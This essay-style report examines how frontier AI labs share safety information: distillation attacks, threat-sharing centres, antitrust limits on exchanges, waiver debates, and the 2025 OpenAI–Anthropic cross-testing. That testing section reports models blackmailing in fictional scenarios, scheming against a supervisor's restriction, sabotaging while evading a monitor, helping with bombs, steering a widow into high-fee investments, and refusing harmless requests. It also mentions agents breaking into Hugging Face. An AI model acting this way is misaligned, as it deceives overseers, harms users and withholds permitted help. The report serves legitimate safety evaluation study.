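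The US government has its own interest in keeping frontier abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which an article in Just Security distinguishes from protecting US firms. On 23 April 2026, the White House science office sent federal agencies a memorandum about Chinese distillation campaigns, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation* (2026). The memorandum included a promise to share intelligence with US AI companies on the attackers and their tactics, Asia Times reported.

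Others doubt the size of the danger. A comment from Fudan University in Shanghai refers to the "so-called" risk of adversarial distillation. When Bloomberg published its report, the three labs had not shown how much of China's progress depended on the practice. They pointed instead to the volume of large-scale data requests, which measures attempts rather than results.

Two hypothetical cases show how the safety and commercial motives differ. If a Chinese lab copied Claude and added equally strong safeguards, Anthropic would still lose customers, but the argument about missing safeguards would no longer apply. If a hobbyist copied Claude, removed its safeguards and gave the result to a few criminals, Anthropic would lose almost nothing, but the public would be in danger. Bloomberg reported that the firms were looking for copying attempts that broke their terms of service, which would include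 both cases. The cooperation therefore probably served both safety and commerce, and the commercial stakes help to explain why three rivals agreed to it.

The exchange has not ended distillation attacks. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the IAPS, a think tank that favours government action, calls industry defences "necessary, but insufficient". US labs were still warning the authorities about distillation in September 2026, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Attackers can also buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties, so a lab that watches its own accounts for suspicious behaviour may see only ordinary customers.

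The case is weak evidence that rival labs will open their safety work to one another. It shows that they will share some information about an outside threat they all face, but none of them had to reveal its own mistakes or accept a competitor's opinion of its safeguards. Bloomberg's report also does not cover how quickly they shared the information or whether doing so stopped any attacks.

### The cybersecurity model

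The agreement most closely resembles the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) used in cybersecurity, through which organisations in one sector warn one another about attacks. There are ISACs for health care, information technology and operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. If criminals attack one hospital with new ransomware, the hospital can describe it to others before they become targets.

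Like the Forum, an ISAC passes warnings among its members and leaves each to act on them. But a hospital that reports ransomware is usually the victim of a crime committed through another company's software, while a frontier lab may be reporting a defect in its own product to the companies most able to profit from the news. Labs will therefore probably hesitate more than hospitals to report problems.

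ISACs can also work more openly. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the centre for operational technology issued an advisory to its members. OT-ISAC's *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), dated 24 July, includes a priority level, a statement that no direct effect on industrial systems had been confirmed, and a note on which members it might concern. Readers can see what the centre told its members and when. The Forum has published nothing comparable about its notices.

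There is no public evidence that the labs used the Forum's channel during that incident or the other agent incidents of the summer, and as of 10 September the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications had no title about them. But exchanges under the agreement are confidential, so the labs may still have used it. The incident would have fitted the third category, which includes both cyberattacks and model autonomy. OpenAI could have warned the other five firms the same day without the public learning of it, or it could have told them nothing.

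The US government also wants an ISAC for AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said policy discussions were still under way and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By July, the White House was launching a separate group for AI developers and essential services to share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That group would deal with flaws in software used by organizations such as banks and hospitals, rather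 than jailbreaks of the AI models themselves.

IT-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for information technology, argues for building on existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole, who heads the Forum, gave Congress similar advice about existing channels in general. This advice is reasonable, because trusted relationships take years to build, but IT-ISAC and the Forum both run channels that would benefit from it.

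Established centres have legal worries too, so the Forum's uncertainty about antitrust law is not a sign that its members are unusually timid. A former federal council gave companies liability protections that let them discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Its replacement offers no such protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, and Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, urged the government to fix this.

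In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. It explains the protections for information companies share and the steps the agency takes when it receives a notice, so a company can read it before deciding whether to send anything. The Forum could easily publish the same kind of procedure without revealing any jailbreaks.

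### Limits and replies

Because sharing is voluntary, each firm can withhold its worst news. No published rule stops a firm from reading everything the other five send and contributing nothing. The Forum argues that firms share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position, so compulsion might make their notices less detailed and more guarded. This argument is convincing for near misses and early suspicions, but less so when a lab has fixed a flaw in its own model and suspects that a rival still has it, because silence then gives the lab an advantage.

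Membership is a second restriction, and it excludes some important developers. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares data on incidents or model failures with other companies. However, six firms with a common contract can speak more freely than 30 with different loyalties and under different laws. The Forum planned in February to try sharing information with other frontier companies. In May it was still working on this expansion, and it has not publicly named any participant that isn't a member.

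The secrecy of the notices is easier to defend than the secrecy of the terms. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and a firm that expected to see its flaws in the news would stop reporting them. The Forum has published the core of the agreement, which is the categories of information and their permitted uses. But attackers would gain nothing from reading a rule that recipients must reply within ten days, if there is one, or from knowing who settles disputes. Publishing such details, or confirming that they don't exist, would help outsiders judge the agreement.

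All the evidence that sharing works comes from the Forum. It has good reason to avoid detailed success stories, because a description of a repaired flaw can lead attackers to models that still have it. It could, with much less risk, report the number of notices in each category, how long recipients took to answer, and what share of notices led to a change. An outside auditor could confirm these figures without publishing the notices. Until then, the claim that sharing has led to concrete improvements is plausible but unverified.

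The agreement also gives nobody the power to examine or judge a member's safety work. This hardly matters for many notices, because the recipient can check them itself. When Lab A sends the eight-message jailbreak, Lab B can type the messages into its own model and see within minutes whether the attack works, without seeing Lab A's files or involving a third party. The two labs may still disagree about how serious the flaw is, but the Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks should narrow that disagreement if assessors apply it consistently.

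A notice about a dangerous capability is harder to check. If Lab A reports that its unreleased model cannot yet plan a cyberattack without help, Lab B can't verify this because it doesn't have the model, the test or the failed runs. Lab B may suspect that Lab A tested carelessly or wants its rivals to relax, but it can only believe the claim or ignore it. Someone outside Lab A would have to see the evidence to find out whether the claim is true, and competition law may make it risky for Lab A to share that evidence with a rival.

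## What competition law lets rival labs exchange

The Forum's members needed lawyers to draft their agreement because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) applies to rivals who exchange information even for a good purpose. Labs would exchange far more material in a safety review than in a notice about a jailbreak. Some of that material is legally harmless, but some could expose both labs to a lawsuit.

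### How US law judges an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides alone to postpone a model does not break it, but two labs that agree to postpone their models might. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal regardless of their effect on competition. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which requires examining that effect.

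A case under the rule of reason has three steps. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance through higher prices or slower innovation. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by producing a better product. If they succeed, the challenger may still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

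Courts generally apply this test to exchanges of information, looking at what the rivals exchanged and how many sellers the market has. When there are few sellers, each can more easily predict what the others will do and compete less. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a lab's lawyers have reason to be careful.

Sharing the eight-message jailbreak is easy to defend under this test, because Lab B can repair its model but learns nothing about Lab A's prices or plans. A release date is harder to defend because it can change what a rival does. If Lab A mentions that its next model will not appear before March, Lab B may drop its plan to launch in January, and customers wait two months longer although neither lab has promised anything. An agreement to slow development raises the same difficulty. Labs compete by improving their models quickly, so such an agreement resembles one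 between manufacturers to make fewer goods.

The labs might reply that a slower pace is safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in a 1978 case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of unsigned opinions from antitrust experts, one contributor thinks this case may stop courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

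The decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States leaves plenty of room for joint safety work. A lab that fixes a jailbreak with a rival's help sells a better product, and courts recognise that as a benefit. But two labs that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would have to defend the agreement with something much closer to the argument the engineers lost, that competition itself threatens safety.

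### From a jailbreak to an agreed delay

Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, consider it safer for rival labs to share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques than to discuss model capabilities, release timing, training investment or the pace of innovation. The ranking below applies that distinction to five items as a guide to risk. The law has no such list, and every case depends on its facts.

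| Item, safest first | What the rival learns | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | How an attack works | It helps the rival defend its model and contains no prices or plans |
| Evaluation method | How to test for a danger | It usually improves testing, but a test that all labs agree to require could shut out smaller companies |
| Unreleased model's scores | How strong the next product is, and perhaps how soon it will be ready | Labs compete on capabilities, so the rival can adjust its own plans |
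| Training plan | What the lab will build, when, and with how much computing power | It reveals future strategy, and a safety reviewer needs little of it |
| Agreed delay | That the other lab will wait too | It limits what customers can buy, and a safety motive may be no defence |

The details of a message can raise or lower its risk under competition law. A jailbreak notice becomes riskier if Lab A adds that it will fix the flaw before its launch in May. Sharing a capability score is less risky if Lab A reveals only that its model stayed below a danger threshold, not how well it did on each task.

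The third item causes the most trouble for a safety review because Lab B's safety case for an unreleased model consists largely of test results, and a reviewer cannot judge the case without them. Some results are more sensitive than others. A competitor learns little about the next product from the fact that a classifier blocked 98 of 100 malware requests, but it learns a great deal from a score showing that the model can complete a week's programming without help.

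### The cybersecurity precedents

Companies have worried about antitrust law before, when they wanted to warn one another about hackers. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce it, issued a joint policy statement to reassure them that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical material such as malware signatures, which differs from information on prices, output or business plans.

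They relied partly on a case from 2000, when the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for sharing information on cyber threats. The institute's rules barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. An AI lab could easily copy the first two bans, but the third is harder to keep when a review covers an unreleased model.

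The 2014 statement describes how two agencies intend to apply the law but does not change it. Congress changed the law in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Act exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another against a cybersecurity threat. It does not protect price-fixing, boycotts or the division of markets.

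The exemption is temporary. Congress passed the Act for ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress then revived it for a few months, and early in 2026 extended it to 30 September of that year. Labs can rely on the exemption for exchanges after that date only if a further renewal is in force. The 2014 statement has no expiry date. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to it in September 2026 when he discussed cooperation on AI safety.

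Even while in force, the Act covers AI flaws unevenly. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system. An attempt to steal a model seems to fit that definition, as does an instruction hidden on a web page that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files. It is doubtful whether the eight-message jailbreak fits. It defeats a safeguard, but the user has an ordinary account, the lab's computers keep working, and the malware harms somebody else later. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen has even less to do with an information system, and a safety case as a whole is well outside the Act.

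Of the Forum's three categories of information, threats have the most legal protection and capabilities of concern have the least. Members who exchange information about those capabilities have to rely on the rule of reason and on choosing their words carefully.

### How a third party changes the analysis

For almost three decades the agencies offered a more precise form of comfort in health care. Hospitals and other providers wanted to compare prices and costs, which are normally the most dangerous subjects for competitors to discuss. Guidance that the agencies revised in 1996 created a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they would not challenge a survey except in extraordinary circumstances:

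- A third party, such as a consultant or a trade association, had to manage the survey.
- The data that providers shared had to be more than three months old.
- At least five providers had to contribute to each published statistic, none of them could account for more than 25% of it, and nobody could be able to work out what a particular provider had reported.

The manager saw all the data and showed the hospitals only averages of old figures. Lawyers in other industries used the same conditions as a rule of thumb. The Justice Department considered the guidance outdated and too permissive towards information sharing, and withdrew it in February 2023. The FTC followed in July.

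A review between two labs would have failed the count in any case. There are two contributors where the rule asked for five, and at least one of them must supply half or more of the material:

largest share ≥ 1 ÷ number of contributors = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

All six of the Forum's member firms could have passed, since equal contributions would be about 17% each, but only with a survey, such as an average of how often their safeguards fail. A reviewer of a safety case needs one lab's full evidence, which averaging would destroy, and needs it before the model is three months old.

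An exchange that failed the conditions was not necessarily illegal. It was judged under the rule of reason, as it would have been without the guidance, and most safety evidence is less dangerous to competition than a price list. The old conditions are still useful to a broker because they identify the risk of one competitor learning another's current position. A broker can prevent that by letting reviewers see Lab B's evidence and telling Lab A's managers only whether it supports Lab B's claim.

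A third party can also make collusion easier. The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a lawsuit filed in 2024, the Justice Department alleged that landlords gave RealPage non-public data on their rents and leases, and that the software used one landlord's data to advise another. Landlords who never spoke to each other could thus charge more than if they had been guessing.

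RealPage and several landlords settled, so no court has confirmed the Department's account of their conduct. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Department proposed similar terms for another landlord, Pinnacle. The terms would bar Pinnacle from using pricing software that relies on other landlords' sensitive data and from passing such data to competitors.

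Similar claims against casinos have had different results. In August 2025, one federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about software that recommended hotel room rates in Las Vegas. In July 2026, another revived a case about Atlantic City, where the casinos allegedly knew that their rivals were supplying non-public data to the same platform. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a law firm's overview, finds that both rulings depended on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information.

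A neutral broker would hold non-public information from both labs, so being a third party does not by itself resolve the competition-law question. Its legal risk depends on how it uses that information. Suppose the broker knows both release dates and tells each lab that it has time for another month of testing. If both follow the advice, the broker has coordinated a delay between the companies, even though they never discussed one. The risk would be lower if the broker never asked for the dates and judged each safety case without regard to the other lab's plans.

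The review terms can create the same problem. If two labs promise that neither will release a model until the other's reviewers are satisfied, each gains some control over when its rival can sell. That turns the exchange of evidence into an agreement about output, the riskiest item in the table. The labs can avoid this by leaving every release decision to the lab that owns the model. Lab B may still decide on its own to wait after reading a critical report.

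European law may be stricter about intermediaries. Mayer Brown notes that EU authorities can pursue collusion through algorithms without proving a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. In February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into suspected information sharing among large hotel chains through a common data provider. An American waiver would not protect the labs from EU or UK authorities.

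### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow development of the most advanced systems together. He expected antitrust problems and thought it would help if the government mediated between the labs or at least enabled their discussions. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government did not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

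OpenAI agreed with much of the essay, but its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters three days later that the company saw no need for a waiver. He revealed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and he cited airlines as companies that help one another on safety (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the same position in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

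FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of firms that ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading companies might use both to keep smaller competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026) treats the request for an exemption as a ruse.

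Other officials, past and present, answered that the labs already have the freedom they need. Mondaq collects their positions:

- Woodward suggested that existing law can accommodate coordination on safety, and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division before him under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He added that AI firms do not have to coordinate to deliver safe products.
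- Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, argued that existing laws are sufficient to deal with dangerous or defective products, and that AI has no exemption from them.

Amodei, Woodward and Kanter were partly answering different questions. Amodei asked for protection for conversations, but in an essay about slowing down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Woodward and Kanter have joint safety work in mind when they call an exemption unnecessary, and neither has promised that an agreed slowdown would be legal. A safety review is much closer to joint safety work than to a slowdown, provided that it does not become a joint decision on release dates.

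That should encourage a lab that wants a rival to examine its evidence. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a company's lawyers must approve a specific exchange, and a former official's opinion in an interview gives them little protection. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of collaboration. On this account, the law is too unclear for a lawyer to let a researcher simply contact a counterpart at another company about a security problem. Lehane's confidence is also fairly new for OpenAI, which was among the labs that had suggested for years that antitrust concerns were a barrier.

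Private lawsuits are another reason for caution, because a successful plaintiff can recover three times the loss. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok, also known as xAI) and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit is at an early stage, and public praise for an essay may be weak evidence of an agreement. Still, it shows that a discussion of safety can quickly lead to litigation, regardless of the Justice Department's position.

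### The exemption in Congress

Some members of Congress had been working on an exemption before Amodei's essay. Representative Bob Latta offered a version in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July and introduced it ten days later as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

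Under the Senate amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed AI risk without telling the government first, as long as they did so in good faith and only for security purposes. The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by foreign rivals, and models that escape human control or improve themselves dangerously. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model because of such a risk, but only after notifying the Attorney General in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction. Latta's version requires them to notify the FTC as well.

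The companies would carry the burden of proof if anyone sued. A company that received information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for other purposes. Exchanges of price or cost information would not be protected. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for coordination outside the listed risks and for bad-faith conduct.

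A brokered review would fit the first half of this text well. The permitted purposes include evaluating, testing and analysing a risk, and "assistance" includes lending staff, so Lab A could send researchers to examine Lab B's evidence on malware. The restriction to security purposes would be harder to satisfy, because the text allows only an "insubstantial part" of other uses, and a researcher who has read a rival's training methods cannot forget them after returning to their own lab. Ordinary alignment research, such as a method for reducing sycophancy, would probably fall outside the listed risks.

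Reports on the bill's progress conflict. An unnamed source in a Bloomberg article, carried by Claims Journal on 15 September, said that the defence bill now included the exemption. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, although her headline mentions only an attempt. The official record of 13 July shows that the Senate left the amendment on the table, available for debate but not adopted. Bloomberg thought it unlikely that Congress would pass any AI proposal before the end of 2026. The labs therefore cannot plan on the exemption.

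### Letters and guidance

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department in writing before they carry it out, and the Department replies with a business-review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The electricity institute received such a letter in 2000. The FTC's advisory opinions serve a similar purpose.

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 preferred this route over an exemption. One wanted "prompt (!)" replies but warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the current agencies would handle it well. Only one seemed willing to accept an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so their answers are informed opinion rather than a survey of the profession.

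A letter covers only the facts in the request, and the Department can change its position later. State authorities and private plaintiffs can still sue, so a letter would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Courts may find the agencies' views persuasive, as Mondaq points out, but they do not have to follow them.

The Justice Department was reportedly considering new antitrust guidance in September, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for such guidance two months later. On 3 December 2026, the Department announced AI guidance on a different subject. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), it covers how prosecutors assess a company's own controls over the AI it builds or uses, including limits on what a system may do without approval.

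Two labs and a broker could ask for a letter without waiting for further guidance. Their request would have to state which evidence each lab hands over, who reads it, how the broker keeps prices and release dates out of the exchange, and who decides whether a model goes on sale. The Department normally publishes the request along with its answer, so the labs would have to make their review terms public. The Forum's members have not made their own agreement public.

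## Direct testing between OpenAI and Anthropic

Two labs can test each other's models without exchanging release dates or training plans if they test only models already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and early July 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, without a broker, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called it the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

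The results are out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out, and the companies have since replaced all six models they tested.

### Models, access and choice of tests

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab also compared the results with those of its own models.

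Each lab tested the other's models through the public API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model. The tests therefore left out any extra instructions and filters in the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Each lab also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models, because they would have interfered with the tests. As a result, the findings don't show what a customer would have seen.

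Each lab picked tests from its own internal collection and changed them as little as possible. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it could not use tests that depend on reading it. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and it published extracts.

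One outsider, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, had a part in the exercise. Anthropic thanked him and three OpenAI employees for "facilitating" it, but did not explain what he did. Apollo had also helped OpenAI design some of its tests. Neither company describes Apollo as having any authority over the results.

### What Anthropic found

In Anthropic's most labour-intensive test, an auditing agent built on Claude Opus 4 turned 250 short scenarios into long conversations with the model being tested, playing the user and inventing instructions, files and tools as it went. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without information identifying the model that had produced them. The average scores cover about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

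In one conversation, a simulated partner at a wealth management firm wanted more fee income, and GPT-4.1 proposed putting 55% of a cautious 68-year-old widow's money into shares and similar assets, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency. Her yearly fees would have risen from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also gave detailed help with drug recipes, bombs and planning attacks, usually after a simple direct request.

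OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most tests, and it was the only model without a sycophancy problem. It also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of the extreme scenarios tested, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also placed the models in fictional situations designed to elicit harmful acts, where o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the situations for these two models, so their rates cannot be compared directly with the other models' rates.

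The Claude models came out worse in a sabotage test, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own test setup, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. In the auditing test, OpenAI's models also had to use tools through a text format that Anthropic had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", but that all of them behaved worryingly in some simulated settings.

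### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested whether the models obeyed their instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, and schemed. In one test of priorities, the model had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to extract it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.

To test how often the models invent facts, OpenAI asked them questions about real people and other short factual questions, with no web access. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about people, but it also made more mistakes. On the short factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers and differed mainly in how often they guessed.

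The scheming test consisted of 13 tasks that OpenAI had designed with Apollo. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that the tool would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times and averaged the results:

average scheming rate = (rate on task 1 + … + rate on task 13) ÷ 13

A single task can dominate this average. A model that schemed every time on one task and never on the other twelve would average 7.7%, so OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each model never schemed. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on did worse, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

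The jailbreak test shows how much a result can depend on grading. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people did something "in the past". An automatic grader rated how harmful each answer was, and the main score covered only the worst tenth of the attempts, or about 120 of 1,200 answers. A safe answer that the grader wrongly marks as harmful moves into that tenth, so 30 such mistakes could make up a quarter of it.

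The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked answers as failures when they steered the user towards something lawful, as Claude's tended to do. One such answer gave a prejudiced landlord a list of legal criteria for choosing tenants.

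### Where the reports leave the reader

Neither lab's published response disputed any of the other's findings. OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as external validation, wrote that the weaknesses largely matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's tests had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. The labs had exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. They have not described any corrections that followed, so they could have settled disagreements privately.

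The two reports are still hard to combine. Anthropic turned off Claude's extended reasoning for its auditing test, while OpenAI left it on for most of its tests, so the two labs often tested Claude under different settings. Readers might also conclude from Anthropic's report that o3 is overcautious and from OpenAI's that Claude is. Both can be true, because Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests in extreme scenarios, while OpenAI counted refusals to answer factual questions.

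The results for o4-mini are less clear. In their summary, Bowman and colleagues rate o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but in the detailed findings they group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including cooperation with misuse. OpenAI found that o4-mini resisted jailbreaks well but schemed more than o3. These results may be compatible, but nobody was responsible for writing a joint assessment.

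Some of the tests were also biased toward one lab's models. OpenAI's staff had found many of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so Claude naturally had less trouble when they reused them on it. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, but its tool format put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Both labs warned readers against exact comparisons for reasons like these.

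Press coverage does not always repeat such warnings. A year later, Mint summarized the exercise by saying that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers and OpenAI's more likely to help with harmful requests. The summary left out the near-tie between the companies in OpenAI's scheming test and o3's strong results on misuse.

The exercise showed that two competitors can run such tests and publish unflattering results about their own products. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run. It wanted more standardisation and thought independent evaluators, such as the UK and US government institutes, would be particularly valuable for this. Anthropic, by contrast, thought close coordination took a lot of work and expected it to remain a small part of its testing. It preferred to publish its test materials for anyone to use.

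### The draft agreement of 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a more formal arrangement. They and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement early in the year, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a summary of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Each company would have API access to the other's commercially available models to look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers, and neither would keep the other's data. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary, adds that the draft excluded unreleased models and that the information came from one unnamed person.

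Accounts conflict on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Mint and Rai, 2026) described negotiations as still in progress. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but its source was a podcast's summary of the reporting.

In its original report, The Information used the past tense in the headline and placed the idea in "the recent past", which makes continuing talks less likely. But according to SBS, a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. That uncertainty does not support the claim that they abandoned it.

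Both companies declined to comment, and neither appears to have announced an agreement since. The best-supported account is that lawyers worked on a draft early in 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the companies signed it, dropped it or are still discussing it, and whether either has tested anything under it. OpenAI's policy chief has confirmed joint safety work with Anthropic and Google, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but it is unclear whether this includes mutual testing.

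A binding contract would give each lab a legal remedy if the other broke the terms. The reported terms don't require either lab to publish results or fix a flaw. They also leave open whether the labs would relax their safety filters again, which is necessary to test the model itself.

The ban on keeping data presumably guards against distillation, but it could also make results harder to check. OpenAI found its grading errors by rereading Claude's answers. If a tester has to delete those answers as soon as the test ends, nobody can use them later to settle a dispute over a score. The effect depends largely on what counts as the other lab's data and how soon the tester must delete it, and neither detail is public.

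### What an API cannot reach

An API lets a tester see a model's answers, but not the work that went into the model or its developer's reasons for releasing it. The tester can also reach only the models that the developer offers through the API. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so Anthropic could not have tested it under the draft even if both companies had signed in the spring.

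In July, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed that rival labs test each other's models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he suggested including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and three or four Chinese companies, but acknowledged that his competitors had not accepted the idea (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*). His plan would let rivals test unreleased models, but the tests would not give them the research behind those models.

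A lab cannot check a rival's unpublished research through an API, because much of it concerns how the rival trains its models. OpenAI could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 this way, because the experiment requires training that version again. It also could not see the methods that Anthropic tried and rejected.

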